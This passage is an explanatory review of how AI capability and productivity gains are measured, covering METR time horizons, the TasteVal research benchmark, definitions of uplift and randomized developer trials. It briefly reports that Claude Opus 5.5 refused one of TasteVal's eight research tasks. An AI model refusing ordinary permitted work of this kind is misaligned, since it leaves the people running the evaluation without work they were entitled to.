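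METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers.

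Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the workforce. The problem with that reading is that METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. An employee has to find out what the boss wants, work with colleagues, and deal with old code that someone else wrote.

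METR accepts much of this. It writes that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It also compares its tasks to what a new hire could do, because the people it times don't know the project, and someone who did would often finish sooner.

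METR defends the trend by noting that it found similar exponential growth in other domains, though with very different horizons. This is decent evidence that the growth isn't limited to tidy programming tasks. It doesn't help much with converting a horizon into the length of project that a company can hand over to AI. In some domains, human time may be the wrong measure altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly for video understanding, and a separate study that found the same across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

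### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn define *research taste* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal (October 2026) gives the model a problem, so it tests only the other two skills. Its eight open-ended tasks include choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. TASTE, a similarly named benchmark from Anthropic, tests judgement of safety research proposals.

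Most tests of AI research have the same agent choose an experiment and write its code, so a low score can come from a bad idea or a bug. TasteVal divides the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words but cannot run it. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and sends back a report. The Researcher then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one H100 or 120 hours have passed. Before the Coder starts each experiment, another language model checks that the description doesn't leave research decisions to the Coder.

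Every participant thus has the same programmer, so differences in the results should come mainly from how participants choose and interpret experiments. Dividing the work could still handicap a model that would learn something from writing its own code. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it performed about as well as it did through the Coder. But the Coder was a copy of Opus 4.8, and other companies' models, or people, might find it harder to work with.

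The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the computing time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert's best solution took 40 hours and the model matches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never matches it, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert reached that score in 10 hours and the model took 40, the multiplier is 0.25. Averaged over tasks and repeated runs, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence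 interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but rescoring everyone on the other seven barely changed the result.

The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But the quality of their final solutions, measured on a scale from the weak solution to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

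Both trends can occur together because progress within a run usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends at 0.95 has a multiplier of 0.5. If the next version ends at 1.0, about 5% higher, its multiplier doubles. That doubling may matter to a lab that is short of computing time, but the slower trend is more relevant to a lab that wants much better solutions.

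The expert baseline is harder to beat than an average expert because it is the best attempt at each task. With 24 people and eight tasks, that is typically the best of about three attempts, and a fourth expert of equal skill would have only a one in four chance of beating it. Opus 5.5's figure, by contrast, averages several runs per task. So the result is fairly strong evidence that the model uses experiments more efficiently than a typical recruit.

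It doesn't follow that Opus 5.5 is better than the best researchers in the world, or than a team that has worked on a problem for a year. Two or three people are also too small a sample to estimate how good the best attempt would have been with different recruits. The confidence interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it probably understates that uncertainty.

Opus 5.5 also cost far less, at an average of $282 per attempt, including the Coder and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. For the price of one expert attempt, a lab could run about 32 Opus 5.5 attempts and keep the best, but only if it can tell which one is best. TasteVal makes this easy by giving every solution a score.

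Some of the experts' habits were better than Claude Fable 5.1's. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell real improvements from chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions by originality. None contained an invented component (one absent from the existing literature), but neither did any of the human solutions. The tasks seem to reward finding and combining known methods. That is a large part of AI research, but the results don't show whether models can invent something like a new architecture.

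### From a score to useful research

TasteVal measures how quickly a participant learns from one experiment after another. Even taken at face value, its results don't support the conclusion that a lab that puts Opus 5.5 in charge of its experiments would progress as if it had 2.3 times as many chips, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments at once but may not learn from each round any faster.

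Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, for instance, that models are improving as fast at picking problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, as they are at designing experiments.

A high score may be due to *contamination*, which means the model saw the answers, or something close to them, during training. MLE-bench is vulnerable because its competitions are old and people have posted winning solutions online. PaperBench may be too, because it uses published papers. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them secret. This is probably the best available protection, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are realistic or the scoring is fair.

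*Saturation* is the opposite problem, since it hides differences that exist. Once several models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them. A pass mark makes this worse, because a model that barely reaches it gets the same credit as one that far exceeds it. TasteVal scores solutions on a continuous scale and uses tasks whose best possible result is far beyond what the experts achieved. However, once a model has beaten the expert's best solution, further improvement doesn't raise TasteVal's compute multiplier.

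Scores also depend on the setup around the model, such as its tools, instructions and budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated multiplier rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, although the interval for the gain includes zero. A company that has spent months fitting a model into its own systems may get more from it than a tester does in a week, while an office that only buys a subscription may get less.

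Perhaps the weakest premise is that success on scored tasks carries over to unscored work. Testers prefer problems that a program can grade because grading by hand is slow and people disagree. Developers also like such problems because they can train a model on them with automatic rewards. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes this point about the original time-horizon tasks, all of which a program could score. Models may therefore perform best on the tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks.

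In harder versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation texts and told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions, so their scores might have fallen too. Both models often responded sensibly by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 looked for public data that resembled the hidden texts, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got misleading results.

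METR uses more than test scores to judge what a model could do in AI R&D. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests. It found that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but thought it unlikely.

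## Three meanings of a productivity gain

The people who use a model mostly care how much more they get done with it, however well it does on tests. This is hard to define because people who get AI change what they work on as well as working faster.

In May 2026 METR published a note that separates three meanings of *uplift*, the factor by which AI increases a person's output. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics. Old tasks are what a person would do on a typical day without AI, such as an ordinary workday in 2021. New tasks are what the same person chooses to do once AI is available, including tasks that don't use it.

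- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with AI.
- *Uplift in value* is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work without it, when the person is free to choose the tasks in both cases.

Value can mean revenue, papers or whatever else the person is trying to maximise. When value has no natural unit, Cunningham and Whitfill compare hours instead, asking how long the person would have needed without AI to produce something equally valuable.

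### An engineer's day

METR's example is a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now finishes four documents and eight code changes.

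With AI, the old tasks would take 4 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 6 hours instead of 8, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take 4 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 12 hours instead of 8, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

To calculate value, one has to assume something about what documents and code are worth. METR uses the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. This rewards balance, since any amount of code is worth nothing without documents. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%. (The formula also explains why the engineer keeps splitting the day equally. No other split gives a higher value, with or without AI.)

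In a more extreme case, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Four hours of coding used to produce 0.8 of a code change and now produces four changes.

| | Code twice as fast | Code five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 4 documents, 0.8 code changes |
| New tasks | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 4 documents, 4 code changes |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 / 6 = 1.33 (+33%) | 8 / 4.8 = 1.67 (+67%) |
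| Uplift in value | √32 / √16 = 1.41 (+41%) | √16 / √3.2 = 2.24 (+124%) |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 / 8 = 1.50 (+50%) | 24 / 8 = 3.00 (+200%) |

So one could truthfully describe the same engineer as 67% more productive or as three times as productive.

### Why value lies in the middle

Under some assumptions, the three measures always come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

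In the case where coding becomes twice as fast, an engineer who keeps the old mix of work can finish the old tasks in six hours, so an eight-hour day has room for 8/6 as many of each. If value grows in proportion to output, that is 33% more value. The engineer would switch to a different mix only if it were at least as good, so the real gain is at least 33%. Uplift on the old tasks leaves out any gain from switching.

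Before AI, the new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of them in an eight-hour day, with twice as many code changes as documents. The engineer chose to do four of each instead, so the old day's work was worth at least two-thirds of the new day's, and the new day's work is worth at most 1.5 times the old. Uplift on new tasks tends to overstate the gain because it is measured on a mix of work that nobody would have chosen before AI.

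*The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) traces this argument to the Russian economist Konüs, who in 1924 proved the same kind of bounds for the cost of living. In his case, prices take the place of hours, and shoppers switch towards goods that have become relatively cheap. If the two bounds are close together, Diewert suggests that an average such as their geometric mean is a good approximation to the true figure. For the engineer, the geometric mean is exactly right because of the square-root formula: √(1.33 × 1.50) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3.00) = 2.24. For an engineer with other priorities, the true figure could be anywhere between the bounds.

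The three measures differ only because the engineer can shift time between code and documents. If every code change needed its own document, the engineer who now codes twice as fast would produce five and a third of each, and all three measures would be 33%.

### Cadillac tasks

Suppose a researcher used to make two charts a month, at five hours each. AI cuts the time to one hour per chart, and the researcher now makes ten a month. AI saves eight hours on the two charts the researcher would have made anyway, and seems to save 40 hours on all ten. But each of the other eight charts was worth less than five hours of the researcher's time, because the researcher didn't make them before, and more than one hour, because the researcher makes them now. The real gain is therefore between 8 and 40 hours a month.

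If the researcher made no charts before AI, the lower bound is zero. METR calls something a *Cadillac task* if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on such new tasks can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the two began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt, which cut months of work to minutes. But earlier tools had already made such apps much faster to build, and they still weren't worth the effort, so the apps can't have been worth very much.

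METR (2026) gives some research examples in a survey that asked technical workers about speed and value separately. One is an interactive dashboard for a dataset, which is nice to have but not important to the project. Another is an academic's website. If the site would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it, uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if AI helps with nothing else. If the academic would have been willing to spend at most ten hours on the site, the week's work is worth 36 + 10 = 46 hours of the usual kind, a 15% gain in value.

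METR (2026) provides some evidence on how common this is. It analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work without AI, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and METR treats them as soft upper limits on the true productivity gain. In a sample of eight code changes, 3.5 were work that the staff member wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The sample is far too small to generalise from, but it would be surprising if such work were rare.

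The transcripts also leave out everything people do without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day, and spends the other half in meetings that AI doesn't speed up, has an uplift on new tasks of only 2.5.

Some of this additional work is useful. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. That work included dashboards, tests, documentation and repairs to badly structured code. A test that catches a bug in an experiment may be worth far more than the time needed to write it by hand. In that case, an engineer who used to skip the test was making a mistake, and one can't infer from that choice that the test had little value.

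Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

### When the order breaks down

The proof assumes that people allocate their time well, that they know how much AI speeds up each task, and that there is a consistent way to count tasks. METR lists ways each assumption can fail in practice.

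People may allocate their time badly because someone rewards them for it. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees had run the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI usage. Suppose the engineer who now codes twice as fast has a boss who counts code changes, so the engineer writes one document and 14 code changes a day. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%, and uplift on new tasks rises to 15/8, a gain of 88%. But value falls from 4 to √14 ≈ 3.74, a loss of 6%. Learning can have a similar effect for a better reason, for example when someone spends a slow week practising with an agent to be more productive in later weeks.

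People can also be wrong about their own speed-up. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Suppose documents and code changes are interchangeable for an engineer, so that value is the total number of both. The engineer thinks AI has halved the time for a code change, but it has raised it from 60 minutes to 75. The engineer therefore codes all day and finishes 6.4 code changes, compared with eight items before AI, so value falls by 20%. Uplift on new tasks is also -20%, because those 6.4 changes took eight hours and would have taken 6.4 without AI. The old tasks would take nine hours with AI, a loss of only 11%. Uplift on new tasks, which should be the highest of the three measures, is therefore lower than uplift on old tasks, which should be the lowest.

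Counting code changes can overstate a gain. If an agent splits every change into two smaller ones, the engineer's log shows eight changes instead of four in four hours. Anyone who counts these like the old ones will calculate gains of 33% and 50%, though nothing useful has changed. Estimates that infer uplift from the volume of code are especially prone to this error. Counting can also understate a gain. Developers told METR that the quality of their work on a given task differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. If the additional tests are valuable, uplift in value could exceed even uplift on new tasks, because a well-tested change and an untested one count the same.

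The proof also holds only if value grows in proportion to output. In the imaginary lab that doubled its experiments but had no capacity to repeat the promising ones, the old tasks got faster while the number of discoveries stayed at four.

### An estimate for the whole economy

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory extrapolated from time savings on individual tasks to the entire US economy. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took the user and how long it would have taken a professional without AI. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80% on average, a fivefold speedup.

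They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of each occupation, and gave each task a weight according to its share of working time and wages. The gain for the economy, in logarithms, is the sum over all tasks of

weight × ln(time without AI / time with AI).

METR simplifies the calculation to 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18, where 0.11 is the approximate share of work, by wages, made up of tasks that Claude regularly helped with. Tamkin and McCrory assume that everyone adopts AI within ten years, so this gain adds 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would double the rate since 2019.

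The weights come from old tasks, but the formula allows for some switching. As Cunningham and Whitfill explain, it assumes that when a task gets faster, people do more of it and still spend the same amount of time on it. The engineer does this. Half the day times ln 2 is 0.347, and *e* to the power 0.347 is 1.41, the same 41% gain as before. So the result can be read as an estimate of uplift in value, if the fivefold speed-up is right.

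METR doubts that a speedup on one request holds for a whole O*NET task, because each O*NET task is a group of tasks. One entry for translators covers legal documents, scientific works and news reports. A user might ask Claude to translate a single paragraph into French, and Claude may well make that five times as fast. The calculation then applies the factor of five to everything in the group.

Suppose a translator used to spend 20 hours a week on contracts that AI can't speed up. The translator now spends 16 hours on contracts and four on casual texts that would have taken 20 hours without AI. The group still takes 20 hours a week, and every transcript shows a fivefold speed-up, so the method counts all the translator's work as five times as fast. But the old tasks are no faster, and uplift on new tasks is (16 + 20)/20 = 1.8. If the casual texts are Cadillac tasks, the gain in value may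 be close to zero.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge assuming that their time estimates hold on average for all instances of a task. Anthropic lists other reasons the figure might be too high. People probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, and the transcripts don't show the time they spend checking and fixing the answers. The figure could also be too low, because it assumes that AI stays as it was in late 2025 for ten years, which has already turned out to be false. METR's objection seems right, but METR didn't measure how much people switch within groups, so nobody knows how large the correction should be.

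In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate to account for tasks Claude fails at, lowering it from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for conversations on Claude.ai and 1.0 for use through its API. It also varied how easily workers can substitute one O*NET task for another. Without accounting for failures, the gain is 0.7 to 0.9 points if substitution is hard and 2.2 to 2.6 if it is easy. Both adjustments still assume that AI speeds up everything within an O*NET task equally, so METR's objection also applies to the revised figures.

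## Randomized trials of AI assistance

Most estimates of uplift depend on how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody has observed. Anthropic's economy-wide figures, for example, use Claude's estimates of that time. A randomized trial measures it by randomly assigning some of the work to be done without AI.

A trial has to compare different bugs, because a developer can't fix the same bug for the first time both with and without AI. If a coin toss decides which bugs the developer fixes with AI, and there are enough bugs, the average time spent on the others is a rough estimate of how long the AI-assisted fixes would have taken without AI.

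### Tasks, people or fixed assignments

An experimenter can randomly decide for each task whether AI is allowed, as METR did in its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Each developer then works both with and without AI, so differences in skill mostly cancel out and even 16 people can give a usable estimate. The weakness is that developers choose which tasks to submit, knowing they may have to do them without AI.

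Randomly assigning AI access to each person lets people with AI change what they work on, so this design can capture the value of new kinds of work. It needs many more participants because people differ so much in output. In three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, according to *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026). But Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can also rise because people split their work into smaller pieces.

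People in the control group may use AI anyway, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls contamination. If AI halves the time a task takes and a fifth of the control group uses it, the trial will show a time saving of about 44% instead of 50%.

The experimenter can also write one assignment, give it to everyone, and let a random half use AI. This keeps participants from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, and it makes the results easy to compare. In one such trial, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most programming, and that the model's training data probably included plenty of similar code.

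### METR's first trial

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and split up any task that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on that task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

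They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, *A* is 1 for AI tasks and 0 for the others, and ε is everything else that affected the time. AI changes the time by a factor of *e* to the power β. A plain comparison of averages put the AI tasks 34% higher. But the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, and after correcting for this METR found that they took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

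For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast 76 minutes with it. After the trial they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting 61 minutes and machine learning experts 62.

The evidence for the slowdown itself is not very strong. By a rough calculation from the interval, if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 3% of such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a limit of 0.5% for new causal claims. The gap between belief and measurement is better supported, because even the favourable end of the interval, 102 minutes, is well above the believed 80. This gap is a problem for anyone who relies on surveys of how much AI helps.

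### Why the developers were slower

The developers were free to ignore AI, so it should have slowed down only those who couldn't tell when it was wasting their time. METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, for example that an odd-looking line of code is needed to handle old data. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and on tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

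One participant reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarding all the changes and writing the code unaided. Another, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project), thought AI had saved three hours. This fits the data, in which developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

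METR found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time, and they rarely used AI on tasks where it was forbidden (three of 54 screen recordings of those tasks). Developers who completed all their assigned tasks still took 21% longer with AI.

The evidence on the other ten was mixed or missing, including on whether practice helps. The only developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience, and had in fact used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Adding this developer moved the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero. (METR had warned that the trial was too small for such comparisons.)

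Easier work may well feel shorter, which may explain part of the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for small new projects or for later models. Models have since improved so much that the 19% figure is out of date, though the lesson about self-assessment may still hold.

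### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI changed the time tasks took by -18% (interval -38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, the change was -4% (interval -15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The more serious problem, according to METR (2026), is that these figures probably leave out the people and tasks that gain most from AI.

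Some developers refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the cut contributed to these problems, but that the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

Some developers also dropped tasks after these were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of their no-AI tasks. If developers drop the slowest no-AI tasks, work without AI will look faster than it is.

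It also became less clear what to count as working time. In the first trial, developers mostly sat with the AI while it worked, but by late 2025 they could start an agent on one task and turn to another. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand, while with an agent it takes an hour from start to finish but only ten minutes of the developer's time. The developer could report that AI made the task 50% longer, counting the full hour, or 75% shorter, counting only the ten minutes.

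### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%.

Now the developer withholds the four tasks that AI is best at. The remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 54 hours with it, so METR would measure a saving of 10%. More tasks wouldn't help. With thousands of developers who all did the same, METR would get a very precise 10%, because the coin toss makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. The confidence interval covers bad luck with the coin, and leaves out the tasks that never reached it. (METR's equation averages logarithms, so for all ten tasks it would give a saving of 51% instead of 38%, which makes the gap even larger.)

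TFD (2026) reanalysed data from the real trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. To estimate how large the bias could be, TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of what METR observed, which raised the estimated speed-up to 20%.

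TFD calls this a rough attempt, and it could be wrong in either direction. One developer believed a task would take two hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 90%, which is far above the averages in the data. If many of the missing tasks were like that, 20% is much too low. But the first trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong, and in the second, tasks on which developers expected to save an hour or more had a fairly modest speed-up. If developers misjudge where AI helps, they may be withholding fairly ordinary tasks, in which case the bias is small.

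METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data provide very little evidence about the size of the increase.

### Better pay and fixed tasks

METR has proposed shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since the developers in the first trial worked about 490 hours in total, or roughly $74,000 in wages at $150 an hour. People may also be more willing to work without AI for a few days than for a few months. But one participant in the first trial said they were unlikely to join another, even after earning that rate, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Short trials also can't include the 20-hour tasks on which agents may save the most time.

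METR could also randomize by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but they would be more likely to refuse to join, since they might have to do all their work without AI.

Fixed tasks solve the problem of withholding most directly. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people try to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person attempted ten papers, with five randomly assigned to be done alone and five with a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The attempts without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. This probably understates the difference, because five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the three-hour time limit and none of those with AI did.

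The statistical evidence for a speed-up is strong, but the five participants wrote the study themselves, so they knew what it was testing and may have hoped for a particular result. They also chose papers with code in Python or R and less than 45 minutes of computing, and had no independent way to check whether a reproduction was correct. A twofold speed-up is useful to people who reproduce papers, but it is weak evidence of how much AI would speed up a research project in which reproducing someone's result takes one week out of 20.

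Fixed tasks also require a fair way to judge the finished work. Automatic tests are convenient but can miss problems. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A trial that stops timing when the tests pass leaves out the time needed to fix those problems.

None of these designs can compare developers who use AI today with developers from 2021. Someone who has worked with agents for a year may have become slower at programming by hand, and a trial will then show a large gain from AI partly for that reason. This gain is the right measure for an employer who wants to know what would happen if the tools disappeared tomorrow, but it overstates how much more gets done than before AI.

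### People, AI and both together

METR's trials compared a person with AI to a person without it. As agents improve, it becomes more important to know whether the person is still needed. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose that an organisation should keep a combined team only if it beats both alternatives:

average result of the team − average result of the human alone > 0, and

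average result of the team − average result of the AI alone > 0.

A doctor might get 80% of diagnoses right alone and 85% with AI, while the AI gets 90% right alone. A trial like METR's would measure the gain of five percentage points, but wouldn't show that the doctor and AI together do worse than the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo found this pattern in all six clinical settings they examined. In a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the human-AI team did better than either alone. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a broader finding that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two alone, with large differences between tasks.

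Reproducing published research is one of the few scientific tasks for which researchers have run randomized comparisons of ways to divide the work between people and AI. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes a trial that split 288 researchers into 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance. The human-only teams reproduced results about as often as the AI-assisted teams, and their success rate was 57 percentage points higher than that of the AI-led teams (*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, 2025). The human-only teams also found significantly more major errors in the papers than either of the other groups, according to an earlier working paper by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues.

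The researchers were presenting these results by July 2025, so their version of ChatGPT is at least that old. Nadgir and colleagues used a much newer model, and their agent completed 19 of its 25 reproductions with no help after it was started. The AI-led approach would presumably do far better now. It is less clear whether it would also find the major errors, because Nadgir and colleagues measured time and didn't test error detection.

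Comparing a human-AI team with the human alone and the agent alone is expensive, because each task has to be repeated once without AI and once without the human. Khosravi and Huo suggest repeating only a random sample of tasks. They predict the missing results from a small pilot, then use the repeated tasks to correct the predictions. If one task in five is repeated, each correction counts five times. Other things being equal, the frequency of each type of repeat should be inversely proportional to the square root of its cost, so a human repeat that costs 100 times as much as an agent's would be done a tenth as often.

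This could also help with METR's problem. Developers would do all their work with AI, and someone else would redo a sample of it without it. But someone who doesn't know the project would be slower than its maintainer, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

### Trials on scientists and AI researchers

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial on scientists. The researchers took 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024, randomly selected half, and emailed their authors AI-generated comments. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revisions than the control group, or one additional revision for every 200 papers. Many authors may never have opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. However, the control group got no email, and a reminder of the paper might prompt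 some revisions by itself. The researchers also counted revisions without having experts judge whether the papers got better.

AI can help people write code faster but leave them with a weaker understanding of it. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* describes a 2026 experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers wrote code both with and without AI. With AI, the median share of the task they completed more than doubled, but their median score on questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. This loss of understanding matters more in research than in most programming, because a scientist who doesn't know what the analysis code does may not notice when it runs the wrong analysis.

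Laboratory work is harder to speed up. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of molecular biology tasks, with either a language model or only the internet for help. AI had no significant effect on whether they completed all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The results surprised many experts because a model had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

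Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. Righetti suggests running such trials about every six months to check predictions based on benchmarks. Righetti expects trials on teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

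There is even less evidence on AI researchers, the group that matters most for AI R&D. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), a study of an AI research workspace, seven doctoral students in AI did research tasks with the workspace while software logged their time. The comparison was their own recollection of how long recent tasks had taken them without AI. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and the recollections may be inaccurate, since the developers in METR's first trial couldn't reliably estimate how much time AI had saved them even on tasks they had just finished.

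## What researchers say about their own productivity

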